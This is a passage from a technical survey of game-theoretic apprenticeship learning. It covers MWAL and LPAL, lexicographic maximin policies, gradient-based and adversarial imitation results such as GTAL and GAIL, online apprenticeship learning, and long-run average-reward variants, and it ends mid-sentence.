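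| Expert | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second | Expert's average | LPAL's average | MWAL's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" | Fast | 1.1 | 10 | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| "Avoid" | Slow | 0 | 10 | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| "Road" | Slow | 1.1 | 0 | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

When the reward consisted only of the expert's best feature, both algorithms matched the expert exactly. Under random rewards, both beat all three experts on average, but LPAL's margin over them was only 28% to 39% as large as MWAL's.

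The guarantee does not explain this gap. Each expert is optimal for one of the allowed rewards, so v∗ is zero in all three games, and both algorithms are guaranteed only to do no worse than the expert. The type of policy does not explain the gap either, since MWAL-Dual returns a stationary policy, as LPAL does, but behaved like the other versions of MWAL.

The averages are too high for reward weights that sum to 1. Under such weights, even a driver with the highest total on every feature would average only (10 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 6.7. The averages fit weights drawn separately between 0 and 1, which would make a policy's average half the sum of its feature expectations. The comparison is still valid, because both ways of drawing the weights rank policies by that sum.

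Syed and colleagues described the problem as a failure to break ties well when several policies are better than the expert's. They recommended MWAL when the expert may be far from optimal, and suspected that the algorithm's guarantee could be strengthened.

### Many policies can share the best guarantee

A game can have many maximin policies. LPAL maximises only the learner's smallest lead, so the policies that attain this maximum can differ in their other leads, and a solver may return any of them.

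The four-style driving example with speed of unknown sign shows how much this can matter. A maximin policy there only has to match the erratic expert's speed, and three policies do this with at most two styles each:

| Policy | Safety per step | Speed per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always erratic (the expert) | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 1/4 careful, 3/4 fast | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2/3 balanced, 1/3 fast | 0.43 | 0.70 |

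These are the corners of the set of optimal solutions, and every other maximin policy is a blend of them. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, stops at a corner, while other solvers may return a blend. All of these are correct solutions to LPAL's program. LPAL could therefore return the erratic expert's policy, even though another policy drives just as fast and is more than four times as safe by this measure.

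MWAL cannot return the erratic style. In each round, its policy is a best response to weights that include a positive weight on safety, since multiplicative weights never reduces a weight to zero. If the two speed weights reward speed overall, fast driving scores higher than erratic driving because it is equally safe and faster. If they cancel out or penalize speed overall, careful driving scores higher than erratic driving. MWAL's lottery therefore contains only the careful, balanced and fast styles. As the number of rounds grows, its speed approaches the expert's, which puts its safety score between 0.30 and 0.43.

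### Lexicographic maximin policies

Melvin Dresher proposed a rule for choosing among optimal strategies in 1961. Applied to apprenticeship learning, it ranks policies by their smallest lead on any feature, then breaks ties by the second-smallest lead, then by the third, and so on. A top-ranked policy is called a lexicographic maximin policy. The balanced and fast mixture wins in the example above, because its sorted leads per step are (0, 0, 0.33), compared with (0, 0, 0.2) for the careful and fast mixture and (0, 0, 0) for erratic driving.

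Syed motivates the rule with a variant of Rock, Paper, Scissors in which the row player has a fourth move, Bomb, that beats everything. The column player always loses to Bomb, so all its strategies are maximin strategies, even playing Rock every time. But if the row player doesn't use Bomb, playing the three moves with equal probability still guarantees a draw on average. The rule selects this strategy because it does no worse than the others against a perfect opponent and gains something against an imperfect one. In apprenticeship learning, the true reward corresponds to an imperfect opponent whenever it gives weight to features other than the learner's worst.

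A lexicographic maximin policy always exists. There may be more than one, but Syed proves that they all have the same lead on every feature. If two had the same leads in a different order, such as (0, 1) and (1, 0), an even lottery between them would be better. In this example, the lottery would have a lead of ½ on both features.

The rule also ranks a policy higher if it improves on one feature without losing on any other. But the rule does not maximise the average reward. *Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) gives an example with the three vectors (5, 2, 4), (2, 6, 3) and (8, 7, 1). The third has the lowest minimum, 1, while the first two tie at 2. The first is the lexicographic maximum because its second-smallest number is 4, and the second vector's is 3. Yet the third has the highest sum, 16, compared with 11 for each of the others. The 2008 driving test scored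 policies by such a sum, so it measured something related to lexicographic optimality but different from it.

### Why multiplicative weights favours the neglected features

After t rounds of MWAL with equal starting weights, the weight on a feature is proportional to β^(tL), where L is the average rescaled lead on that feature. Features with smaller leads therefore have more weight. The next policy is a best response to these weights, so it tends to improve the features in the order the lexicographic rule considers them.

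Suppose that β is 0.9 and the average rescaled leads on three features are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. After 100 rounds, the features have weights of 52%, 30% and 18%. If these averages stay the same, the weights after 1,000 rounds are 99.5%, 0.5% and 0.003%. The planner then optimizes almost entirely for the first feature, but among policies that are equally good on it, even a weight of 0.5% is enough to favour those that do better on the second. LPAL has no equivalent of these small weights.

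Syed shows that MWAL converges to a lexicographic maximin policy for some games, as we would expect from the argument, but fails to do so for infinitely many others.

### A game in which multiplicative weights fails

The counterexamples have three rows and four columns and depend on two numbers, a and ε. With a = 0.4 and ε = 0.05, the rescaled leads are:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 |
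|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Feature 2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Feature 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In every column, features 1 and 2 average 0.4, so no policy can guarantee more than that. An even lottery over policies 1 and 2 gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.8), which is the lexicographic maximum. An even lottery over policies 3 and 4 gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), which has the same guarantee but only half the value on feature 3.

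Multiplicative weights ends up with the wasteful lottery. Compared with policy 1, policy 3 gains 0.05 on feature 1, loses 0.05 on feature 2 and loses 0.4 on feature 3. It is the better response whenever

0.05 (W₁ − W₂) > 0.4 W₃

that is, when the weight on feature 1 exceeds the weight on feature 2 by more than eight times the weight on feature 3. The same holds for policies 4 and 2 with features 1 and 2 exchanged.

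All weights start equal, and the learner alternates between policies 1 and 2. This keeps W₁ and W₂ close, but they are never equal after an odd number of rounds. W₃ shrinks much faster because the lead on feature 3 is twice as large. With β at 0.9, the small difference between W₁ and W₂ exceeds eight times W₃ after 159 rounds. From round 160 on, the learner alternates between policies 3 and 4. Feature 3 then loses weight no faster than the other two, so its relative weight stops falling. But it never recovers, and the learner does not return to policies 1 and 2.

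The average on feature 3 is 0.46 after 1,000 rounds and 0.41 after 10,000, and approaches 0.4 instead of 0.8. Syed proves that for any fixed β below 1, the result stays at least a − 2ε (0.3 here) away from the lexicographic maximum on some feature. MWAL's formula sets β closer to 1 when the user plans more rounds. This delays the switch, but not enough to stop the average on feature 3 from falling, from 0.56 for a run of 1,000 rounds to 0.46 for 10,000 and 0.41 for a million.

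The driving example with speed of unknown sign fails for the same reason. The learner stays ahead of the expert on safety, so the weight on safety keeps shrinking relative to the weights on speed and its negation. Eventually any difference between those two weights outweighs safety, and the planner returns either fast or careful driving, never balanced driving. The lottery's safety score then approaches 0.30, compared with 0.43 for the lexicographic policy. That is still three times the score of the erratic expert, whose policy LPAL may return.

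Syed proposes a small change, the MW(λ) algorithm, which mixes the adversary's weights with equal weights in every round. With n rows, each row then has at least λ/n of the total weight. In the example above, λ = 0.01 is enough, because feature 3 always has at least a third of one percent of the weight. This outweighs the imbalance between the other two features, and the learner alternates between policies 1 and 2 permanently. Syed proves that the change works for this family of matrices. However, the adversary no longer plays its best strategy, which can lower the learner's guarantee on the rescaled leads by up to λ.

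Abernethy and colleagues later found a more general remedy. They shrank the adversary's step size in proportion to 1/t in round t, instead of keeping β constant, and proved that multiplicative weights then converges to the lexicographic maximum of any convex polytope (the set of all weighted averages of finitely many points). The leads a learner can achieve form a convex polytope because there are finitely many deterministic policies, and a lottery over them achieves a weighted average of their leads. The result therefore applies to the apprenticeship game, but not to MWAL as published.

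### When the last policy is enough

Syed also identifies a condition under which the original algorithm succeeds. If no two leads of a lexicographic maximin policy are equal, and β is close enough to 1, multiplicative weights converges to the lexicographic maximum. β is close enough when it is at least 1/(1 + δ/2), where δ is the smallest gap between any two of the rescaled leads.

The result applies to the policy of the last round, not only to the average over all rounds. For MWAL this means that if the number of rounds T is large enough, the last policy π_T satisfies

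V(π_T) ≥ V(expert) + v∗

with no error term, assuming exact planning and exact feature expectations. The user can discard the lottery and keep one deterministic policy.

In the proof, one feature has a strictly smaller lead than the others, so its weight grows exponentially relative to theirs. From some round on, its weight is so large that every best response does as well as possible on that feature. The choice among such policies then depends on the remaining features, which form a smaller game of the same kind, and the argument repeats. The first step fails in the 3 × 4 counterexample because two features tie for the smallest lead and neither ever dominates the other.

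The driving example satisfies the condition if the erratic expert is replaced with a reckless one that scores 0 on safety and 0.9 on speed, and both signs are known. No style is faster than this expert, so the value of the game is zero, and always driving fast is the lexicographic maximin policy, with leads of 0 on speed and 0.1 on safety. The rescaled gap is 0.025, which requires β to be at least 0.988. With β at 0.99, MWAL chooses balanced driving for 226 rounds and fast driving from then on. The last policy meets the guarantee exactly, but the lottery is always slightly slower than the expert because it includes the opening rounds.

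The original driving example does not meet the condition, since its maximin policy leads the erratic expert by 0.125 on both features. No single policy would be enough there either, because no pure style guarantees a lead above zero. Syed proves that whenever the condition holds, a deterministic lexicographic maximin policy exists and the adversary has only one optimal strategy, which puts all the weight on one feature. A game in which the learner needs to mix policies therefore cannot meet the condition. Neither can a game that includes both a feature and its negation, because the learner's lead on each is zero.

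A user also can't check the condition in advance. The gaps between the sorted leads determine how close β must be to 1 and how many rounds are enough, and nobody knows those gaps before solving the game.

### How units change the maximin policy

The 2007 game does not require the designer to specify the trade-offs between features, but the scale of each feature affects the result. Syed asks whether a car would drive faster if its speed feature were measured in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour.

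In the driving example with both signs known, the learner mixes balanced and fast driving so that its leads on safety and speed are numerically equal. Let p be the probability that it drives balanced. If the designer halves all the safety scores, the safety lead becomes 0.25p and the speed lead remains 0.2 − 0.3p. The two are then equal at p = 4/11, or about 0.36, instead of 1/4. With the original safety scores, changing speed from miles to kilometres multiplies the speed lead by about 1.61, which gives p of about 0.33. The table shows the leads in the original units.

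| Change | Share of balanced | Lead on safety | Lead on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Safety scores halved | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Speed in kilometres | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The car drives more slowly after the change to kilometres because the larger numbers turn the same improvement in speed into a larger lead, and the learner trades some speed for safety to keep the two leads equal. Neither policy is wrong, since each gives the largest guarantee in its own units, but a designer who treats the choice of units as a formality will influence the trade-off unintentionally.

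Syed proves that a lexicographic maximin policy is still a maximin policy after some changes of this kind. This holds if the designer applies the same linear change to all the features that tie for the smallest lead, and the leads on all other features are still larger after any linear changes of their own. The policy may no longer be lexicographic maximin, however.

An arbitrary maximin policy lacks this protection, as the 3 × 4 game shows. The even lottery over policies 1 and 2 initially has the same guarantee as the even lottery over policies 3 and 4. If features 1 and 2 are multiplied by 1.5 and feature 3 is unchanged, the first lottery yields (0.6, 0.6, 0.8) and guarantees 0.6, the new value of the game. The second yields (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) and guarantees only 0.4.

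In the driving example with known signs, safety and speed tie for the smallest lead, so the theorem covers only changes that affect both equally. When the sign of speed is unknown, speed and its negation tie at zero, and the theorem guarantees that the lexicographic policy of 2/3 balanced and 1/3 fast remains a maximin policy if the designer halves the safety scores or switches to kilometres. The introduction to Syed's thesis calls the multiplicative-weights algorithm "particularly insensitive" to units, but this is true only when the algorithm reaches a lexicographic maximin policy and the change meets the theorem's conditions.

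### A sequence of linear programs

Solving several linear programs in a row can also find lexicographic maximin strategies. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, showed how to do this in polynomial time. Dresher's original procedure lists all the corners of the set of optimal strategies, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the game. The faster method instead finds the value of the game, then uses a second program to find the opponent's pure strategies against which some optimal strategy gives more than the value. It keeps the payoffs against the other pure strategies at or above the value, maximises the smallest of the remaining payoffs, and repeats until no payoff can rise further.

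The title refers to proper equilibria. Roger Myerson introduced this refinement of equilibrium in 1978 to rule out strategies that make no sense if an opponent makes a mistake. In zero-sum games, a pair of lexicographic optimal strategies is a proper equilibrium. *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) extended the approach to games in which the players move in turn. According to *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form* (2026), virtually every other algorithm for proper equilibria relies on a scheme that essentially requires sorting all the pure strategies, which is impractical when there are exponentially many.

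Syed preferred multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning because the method for matrix games takes time that grows with the number of columns, but LPAL avoids this difficulty by using visit counts. After solving LPAL's program, one can solve another that keeps the constraints for the features that cannot rise above v∗ and maximises the smallest lead on the rest. In the driving example with speed of unknown sign, the first program finds a value of zero. The second requires the learner to match the expert's speed and maximises safety, which gives a mix of 2/3 balanced and 1/3 fast.

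With k features, this requires solving at most 2k programs, each roughly the size of LPAL's. On the largest grid of 2008, which had 64 features, one program took 589 seconds, so 128 programs could take 21 hours if each took as long as the first, compared with 25 minutes for MWAL with policy iteration. In practice the running time should be shorter, because features often drop out several at a time and each solution provides a starting point for the next program.

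Numerical solvers stop at a small error, and Abernethy and colleagues show that for some sets even a tiny error at each stage can lead to an answer far from the lexicographic maximum. They also prove that this cannot happen for a convex polytope, as in the apprenticeship game, if the tolerance is small enough.

### Whether ties explain the driving test

In the thesis, Syed notes that only MWAL has lexicographic properties and writes of the 2008 results, "we speculate that this accounts for the difference." Syed does not compute a lexicographic maximin policy for the simulator or check whether the sorted leads there are distinct.

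The published averages contain one piece of evidence in favour. If the random weights were independent draws between 0 and 1, a car that always drives at medium speed, never crashes and never leaves the road would average (7.5 + 5 + 5)/2 = 8.75. MWAL scored 8.76 with the "Avoid" expert. Driving this way is probably also the lexicographic maximin policy. No policy can beat that expert on collisions, and medium is the fastest speed at which the car can always avoid them while staying on the road. The expert's own average implies that never leaving the road gives a lead over the expert of about 2.4, slightly less than the 2.5 from medium speed, so the lexicographic rule would not give up any time on the road for more speed.

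A simpler explanation may be enough, though. Because every feature keeps some weight, no other policy can beat a policy in MWAL's lottery on one feature without losing on another. LPAL's policy does not have this property. In the driving example with speed of unknown sign, this property alone raises MWAL's safety score from a possible 0.10 to at least 0.30, even though MWAL does not reach the lexicographic maximum. The 2008 averages are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

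Later work has not settled the matter. Abernethy and colleagues advanced the theory but did not use the driving simulator. The version of LPAL that Brown and colleagues tested allows weights of either sign, so every maximin policy matches the expert on every feature, leaving no ties for a lexicographic rule to break. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would run the sequence of linear programs on the simulator with the three experts of 2008 and compare the resulting averages with those of MWAL and LPAL.

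## Playing the game from sampled experience, from 2016 on

MWAL and LPAL work on problems small enough to write out in full. LPAL needs every transition probability and a variable for each state-action pair, and MWAL needs a near-optimal policy for a new reward in every round. Neither requirement is met for a simulated walking robot, whose state is a list of joint angles and speeds that can take infinitely many values. A learner can only run the simulator and record what happens.

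Trial-and-error learning could replace MWAL's planner, but it would require an enormous amount of simulation. In Ho and Ermon's 2016 experiments, training one policy for a walking robot took about 25 million simulated steps, so 1,000 rounds of MWAL would take about 25 billion. Nobody could also check that each policy stayed within the planning error that MWAL's guarantee allows, because training neural networks this way gives no bound on that error.

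### Gradient steps against the worst reward

Ho and colleagues replaced the planner with small improvements to a single policy. The policy π_θ has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and the learner tries to raise its smallest lead over the expert:

F(θ) = min over w of [w·μ(π_θ) − w·μ_E]

With the weights of the 2007 game, the worst reward for a given policy is the one feature on which its lead is smallest. A slight change in θ does not alter which feature that is, unless two are tied. The direction that raises F fastest is therefore the one that raises the policy's value when that feature alone is the reward. Each iteration has four steps:

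1. Run the current policy and record some trajectories.
2. Average the discounted features along them, subtract the expert's averages, and find the feature with the smallest lead.
3. Treat that feature as the reward, and estimate from the same trajectories which actions led to more of it.
4. Make those actions slightly more likely.

The third and fourth steps use a standard formula, the policy gradient:

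∇F(θ) = E[Σ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)]

Here Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total of the worst feature after taking action a in state s. The formula does not contain the transition probabilities, so an average over sampled trajectories is enough to estimate it.

In the four-style driving example, suppose the learner starts by choosing each style with probability 1/4. The learner leads the erratic expert by 0.325 per step on safety and trails by 0.125 on speed. Speed is its worst feature relative to the expert, so the first gradient step uses speed as the whole reward and moves probability away from careful driving, mostly to fast driving. Once the two leads are equal, the worst feature can change from one step to the next, and the step size has to shrink for the policy to converge.

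Simple estimates of the gradient are very noisy, so Ho and colleagues' main version uses trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far the action probabilities may move in one step. The worst reward can change during a step, so the algorithm recomputes it as the policy moves, by reweighting the trajectories it already has. The recomputation adds almost nothing to the running time. On a task with moving targets, an iteration took 8 to 9 seconds either way.

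The gradient method has a weaker guarantee than LPAL. LPAL's program is linear in the visit counts, so its solver finds the best policy overall. The same objective is not linear in θ, so the gradient steps may end at a policy that no small change improves, even if a very different policy would be better. The policy they reach need not match the expert.

The loss in performance was small on grids. Ho and colleagues compared the simpler version of their method with LPAL on 64 by 64 grids, using non-negative weights, and it reached at least 98% of LPAL's performance from similar numbers of demonstrations. On a grid with 65,536 states, it took about 4 minutes and LPAL took 10 on average. These tests computed the gradient exactly from the known transition probabilities, so they measured the performance lost by settling for a local optimum, but not the effect of noisy samples. The experts were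 also optimal, so the method could not outperform them.

For larger tasks, Ho and colleagues allowed weights of either sign, which makes the learner imitate the expert. One task was a driving simulator in which the policy received 610 numbers from simulated rangefinders instead of the full state. The learner trained on demonstrations of three human driving styles and reproduced the general character of each, but drove more slowly. The difference in speed was largest for the evasive style, where the human averaged 149.5 km/h and the learner 110.4.

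### How the game-theoretic baseline scored

Ho and Ermon used the same method as a baseline for their own algorithm. They called it game-theoretic apprenticeship learning (GTAL) when the weights were non-negative, as in the 2007 game. A second baseline, feature expectation matching, differed only in using Abbeel and Ng's weights, which could be positive or negative. The experts were policies that TRPO had trained on each task's true reward, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs.

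Three of the tasks were classic small control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The table gives GTAL's average score by number of demonstrations, with higher scores being better. The last column gives the score of Ho and Ermon's own algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), with the most demonstrations.

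| Task | Random policy | Expert | GTAL, 1 | GTAL, 4 | GTAL, 7 | GTAL, 10 | GAIL, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 19 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Acrobot | −200 | −75 | −81 | −95 | −96 | −94 | −79 |
| Mountain Car | −200 | −99 | −115 | −144 | −129 | −120 | −101 |

The next four tasks were simulated bodies that have to move forward.

| Task | Random policy | Expert | GTAL, 4 | GTAL, 11 | GTAL, 18 | GTAL, 25 | GAIL, 25 |
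|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −282 | 4,463 | 1,008 | 226 | 1,084 | 870 | 4,840 |
| Hopper | 14 | 3,571 | 3,065 | 3,503 | 3,201 | 3,459 | 3,561 |
| Walker | 1 | 6,717 | 4,946 | 6,139 | 5,289 | 4,688 | 6,832 |
| Ant | −70 | 4,228 | −5,744 | −6,252 | −3,067 | −3,271 | 4,133 |

On the hardest task, a humanoid with 17 control inputs, GTAL scored 5,096 with 80 demonstrations, 5,412 with 160 and 5,146 with 240. The expert scored 9,575, and GAIL scored more than 10,000 with each number of demonstrations.

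GTAL scored close to the expert on Cartpole and Hopper, reached about half the expert's score on the humanoid, and did far worse than random actions on Ant. More demonstrations did not consistently help, so a lack of expert data does not explain the poor results. GTAL's best result on Walker came with 11 demonstrations, and it did better on HalfCheetah with 4 than with 25.

The choice of signs does not explain the results either. For every number of demonstrations tested, GTAL beat feature expectation matching on Walker and HalfCheetah and lost to it on Mountain Car.

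### Whether fixed features were to blame

Ho and Ermon argued that the fixed list of features limits apprenticeship learning. They proved that apprenticeship learning, with a small bonus for randomness added to the objective, is equivalent to first inferring a reward from the expert and then training a policy on it. The inferred reward must be a weighted sum of the features, so if no such sum explains the expert's behaviour well, the learner has no adequate reward to train on.

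They consider it a defect that a policy can do better than the expert on every allowed reward without behaving like the expert. For Syed and Schapire, finding such a policy was the purpose of the game. The two views differ on how much to trust the designer's features. A policy that beats the expert on every feature is an improvement if the features and their signs capture what matters, but otherwise it can still fail at the task. The scores on Ant are consistent with that kind of failure, but also with gradient steps that got stuck at a poor local optimum.

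GAIL removes the list of features. It replaces the adversary's weights with a neural network classifier trained to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. The learner earns reward for pairs that the classifier misclassifies as the expert's. With a perfect classifier, the learner's loss measures the distance between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures and is smallest when they are equal.

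An unrestricted class of rewards would also force the occupancy measures to match, but it is useless with real data because a finite set of demonstrations leaves most state-action pairs unvisited, and exact matching would forbid the learner from ever visiting them. GAIL's classifier generalizes from visited pairs to unvisited ones. But its objective is still imitation, so it does not reward improving on the expert, even when everyone would agree that an improvement exists.

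Later evidence weakens the case against fixed features. In 2021, Shani and colleagues trained policies on similar simulated bodies, from 10 demonstrations each, and compared rewards linear in the features with rewards computed by a neural network. The linear version did almost as well, and both did better than GAIL in most of their tests. Shani and colleagues suggest that a linear reward can lead to an optimal policy even when it cannot represent the true reward exactly. Their adversary also changed its rewards gradually, whereas GTAL's switches at once to the worst feature. This difference may explain some of GTAL's poor scores, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

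### Two players that both learn gradually

Shani and colleagues' algorithm, Online Apprenticeship Learning (OAL), gives both players a low-regret rule, so neither has to compute a best response. The proof of MWAL's guarantee needs only one change to allow this. With L(w, ψ) as the learner's lead, w̄ as the adversary's average weights and R as the learner's total regret over T rounds,

v∗ ≤ max over ψ of L(w̄, ψ) ≤ (1/T) Σ L(wₜ, πₜ) + R/T

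The second inequality follows from the definition of regret, which says that no fixed policy would have beaten the learner's sequence by more than R in total. MWAL's best responses make R at most zero, while in OAL R can be positive but grows more slowly than T. The rest of the proof is unchanged. The final shortfall is the sum of the two players' average regrets, plus the error in estimating the expert.

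In each episode, OAL runs its current policy once, updates its estimates of the transition probabilities, and evaluates the policy in the estimated model. It then adjusts the policy in every state by a multiplicative rule:

πₜ₊₁(a|s) ∝ πₜ(a|s) · exp(η Qₜ(s, a))

η is the step size, and Qₜ is the estimated value of each action under the adversary's current reward. The learner here uses multiplicative weights over actions, whereas in MWAL the adversary uses them over features.

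In the driving example, when safety and speed have equal weight, MWAL's learner immediately switches to balanced driving all the time. A learner that starts with equal probabilities and uses η = 1 makes a much smaller change, raising balanced driving from 25% to 27.6%, lowering erratic driving to 22.6%, and putting the other two styles at 24.9% each.

In the version with a proof, the adversary assigns a separate cost between 0 and 1 to each state-action pair at each time step. It raises the cost of pairs that the learner visits more often than the expert, and lowers the cost of those that it visits less often. Although the costs are never negative, the learner still cannot guarantee a lower total cost than the expert's. Both the learner's and the expert's visit probabilities sum to 1 at each time step, so unless the two distributions are identical, the learner visits some pair more often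 than the expert does, and the adversary can make that pair the only costly one. The value of the game is therefore zero, and the learner can achieve it only by matching the expert's visit probabilities.

### The regret bound and the need to explore

The bound compares the learner's total cost over K episodes with the expert's, under whichever allowed cost is worst for the learner. With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and N demonstrations, the excess is at most of order

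√(H⁴S²AK) + √(H³SAK²/N)

apart from logarithmic factors. Dividing by K gives the excess per episode, √(H⁴S²A/K) + √(H³SA/N). The first term shrinks as the learner gains experience. The second depends only on the number of demonstrations, so no amount of practice reduces it.

Like most bounds of this kind, this one is very conservative. With 100 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, bringing each term down to 1 (on a scale where an episode's total cost is at most 10) takes 400 million episodes and 400,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants and logarithms. More importantly, the bound counts actual interactions with an unknown environment, while MWAL's bound counts planning problems in a known one.

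OAL explores to learn the transition probabilities, adding a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has seldom tried. Abbeel and Ng argued in 2005 that expert demonstrations make exploration unnecessary, because they reveal the dynamics wherever the expert goes. Their result requires on the order of 1/ε³ demonstrations for an error of ε. Shani and colleagues reply that with fewer demonstrations, the learner cannot estimate the dynamics accurately even in places the expert might visit.

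Their small-scale experiment supports this. They ran OAL with and without the bonus on a problem with a finite set of states, 400 times for each number of demonstrations. Regret was consistently lower with the bonus, even when the learner first estimated the transition probabilities from the demonstrations. When demonstrations were plentiful, copying the expert's action in each state was enough.

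This improves on the method Syed and Schapire sketched for unknown transitions, which stays within the part of the environment the expert has shown. A learner that explores can find out what happens when it drives carefully or fast, even if the expert only drives erratically. But OAL's theorem does not guarantee that the learner will use that knowledge to beat the expert, because its class of costs requires imitation.

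### Which player may respond at once

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) places these algorithms in a common scheme. It considers any objective f that is a convex function of the learner's visit counts d, such as the distance to the expert's counts. A standard identity rewrites the objective as

f(d) = max over λ of [λ·d − f∗(λ)]

where f∗, the convex conjugate of f, is a function that depends only on λ. Minimising f is then a game in which an adversary sets the costs λ and the learner faces an ordinary planning problem with reward −λ. If both players have low regret, the average of the learner's visit counts comes close to minimising f.

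The algorithms differ in how the two players choose their moves. In both MWAL and the projection algorithm, the learner plays a best response. The adversary uses multiplicative weights in MWAL, while in the projection algorithm it picks the worst reward for the average of all the learner's past policies. (The introduction to Shani and colleagues' paper swaps the origins of these two algorithms, but the later description is right.) In OAL, both players update gradually.

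Under this scheme, abandoning best responses also reduces the number of samples needed when the learner must gather its own data. If the adversary's average regret falls like 1/√T, as in MWAL, reaching error ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples when the learner approximates a best response in every round, but only 1/ε² when it makes one low-regret update per round. Both figures assume that the adversary has access to the learner's true visit counts, which in practice it would have to estimate.

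If each player responds only to the other's last move, the method can fail. In the driving example, suppose the learner starts with careful driving. Its worst feature is speed, so the adversary puts all the weight there and the learner switches to fast driving. The worst feature is now safety, so the learner returns to careful driving, and the cycle never ends. Averaging the two policies does not help, because an even mix of careful and fast driving beats the expert by 0.4 per step on safety but trails by 0.2 on speed.

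Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, warns against such loops when training an imitator against an evaluator. The evaluator tries to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from a human's, and the imitator tries to pass as human. The post recommends multiplicative weights, which it describes as training against all past strategies equally, with a reward for being unpredictable. This description is accurate, since the rule's probabilities minimise the total past loss minus a bonus for randomness.

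The same post identifies a problem that the 2007 game excludes by assumption. In its example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot do. The evaluator may learn to recognise humans by the stars, and a learner trained to pursue stars may score very few points, although it could have scored as well as the human. The proof that v∗ is never negative assumes that the learner can find an optimal policy for every reward. A neural network may fail to do this, and the adversary can then concentrate on whatever the network does worst. Christiano suggests that the human stop collecting stars and demonstrate something the learner can reproduce.

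### Faster convergence with away steps

The number of rounds matters even where planning is possible. The modified projection algorithm of Zahavy and colleagues gets its logarithmic rate from "away steps". In the original algorithm, a poor policy from an early round stays in the mixture, and its probability shrinks only as later policies are added. An away step directly reduces the probability of the policy that most worsens the mixture, and can remove that policy altogether.

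Their bound on the squared distance to the closest achievable feature expectations falls by a factor of exp(−ρ/2) per round, where

ρ = (1−γ)²C²/(4k)

for k features. The constant C measures the smallest gap between a face of the set of achievable feature expectations and the corners not on that face. It depends on the dynamics and the features, and nobody knows it in advance for a large problem.

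For the four driving styles, C is √2, so ρ is 0.0025, and the bound allows about 3,700 rounds for each extra decimal digit in the distance. This bound is loose for a problem with only four policies, but it shows that a logarithmic rate can still mean many rounds. In tests on a 5 by 5 grid and a highway simulator, with trial-and-error learning as the planner, the version with away steps converged clearly faster than the original. Its advantage grew as the planner and the estimates of feature expectations became more accurate.

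A longer version of the paper by Zahavy and colleagues adds a stochastic variant that does not need precise estimates of the feature expectations.

### Average reward without a known mixing time

Discounting suits tasks in which early rewards matter more, but a lift controller that runs for years should perform well on average over the long run. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) adapts MWAL to this long-run average criterion. The feature expectations become long-run averages, and the game matrix again contains the learner's value minus the expert's for each feature. The weights remain non-negative and sum to 1, so the learner can still outperform the expert.

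The expert's long-run averages are difficult to measure. They depend on how often the expert visits each state after the influence of the starting state has faded. The time this takes, called the mixing time, is usually unknown. If an observer stops too early, the estimate is biased.

Coupling from the past, which James Propp and David Wilson published in 1996, gives exact samples without this knowledge. It simulates one copy of the process from every state, adding random moves further and further back in time until all the copies end in the same state at time zero, and returns that state as the sample.

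For example, a process might have two states. From state 1 it stays or moves to state 2 with equal probability, and from state 2 it always returns to state 1. In the long run it spends 2/3 of its time in state 1. Two copies that run forwards can meet only in state 1, so stopping at their first meeting would always return state 1. Working backwards corrects this. With probability 1/2, the last move brings both copies to state 1. Otherwise the last move swaps them, and if the move before it brought both copies to state 1, the swap takes both to state 2. Continuing backwards gives state 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, which is 2/3.

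With m samples of this kind from the expert, T rounds of the modified MWAL return a lottery whose average reward is at least the expert's plus v∗ − ε, with probability 1−δ, if

T = 144 ln k/ε² and m = 18 ln(2k/δ)/ε²

For 10 features, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 33,000 rounds and 10,800 samples. Neither number depends on a discount factor or the length of a trajectory.

However, the method needs an expert who can choose an action in any state the simulation reaches, not just a set of recordings. The number of choices per sample is on the order of |S| times the mixing time. With 100 states and a mixing time of 10, the 10,800 samples would require on the order of ten million choices.

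A second version doesn't require the expert to start in every state. Each round samples a state from the learner's long-run distribution and generates two trajectories from it. One follows the expert throughout, and the other takes the learner's action first and then follows the expert. The difference between the features collected until the two trajectories meet equals, on average, the learner's lead. These estimates can vary widely, and the required number of rounds grows with the square of their typical size. The expert must also remain available throughout training.

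Both versions remove a restriction on how to measure the expert, but they still need the transition probabilities and an optimal policy in every round. These requirements kept MWAL from being used on large problems.

### How weights of either sign remove the lead

Many of these successors no longer play the 2007 game, because they allow reward weights of either sign, so that any lead on a feature counts as an error. The difference is easy to overlook when a paper states its objective as a distance, as *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* does for MWAL. The distance there is the largest absolute gap,

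max over i of |μ_E(i) − μ_π(i)|

whereas the original game minimises the largest shortfall,

max over i of [μ_E(i) − μ_π(i)]

In the driving example, the two objectives rank the same policies in opposite orders:

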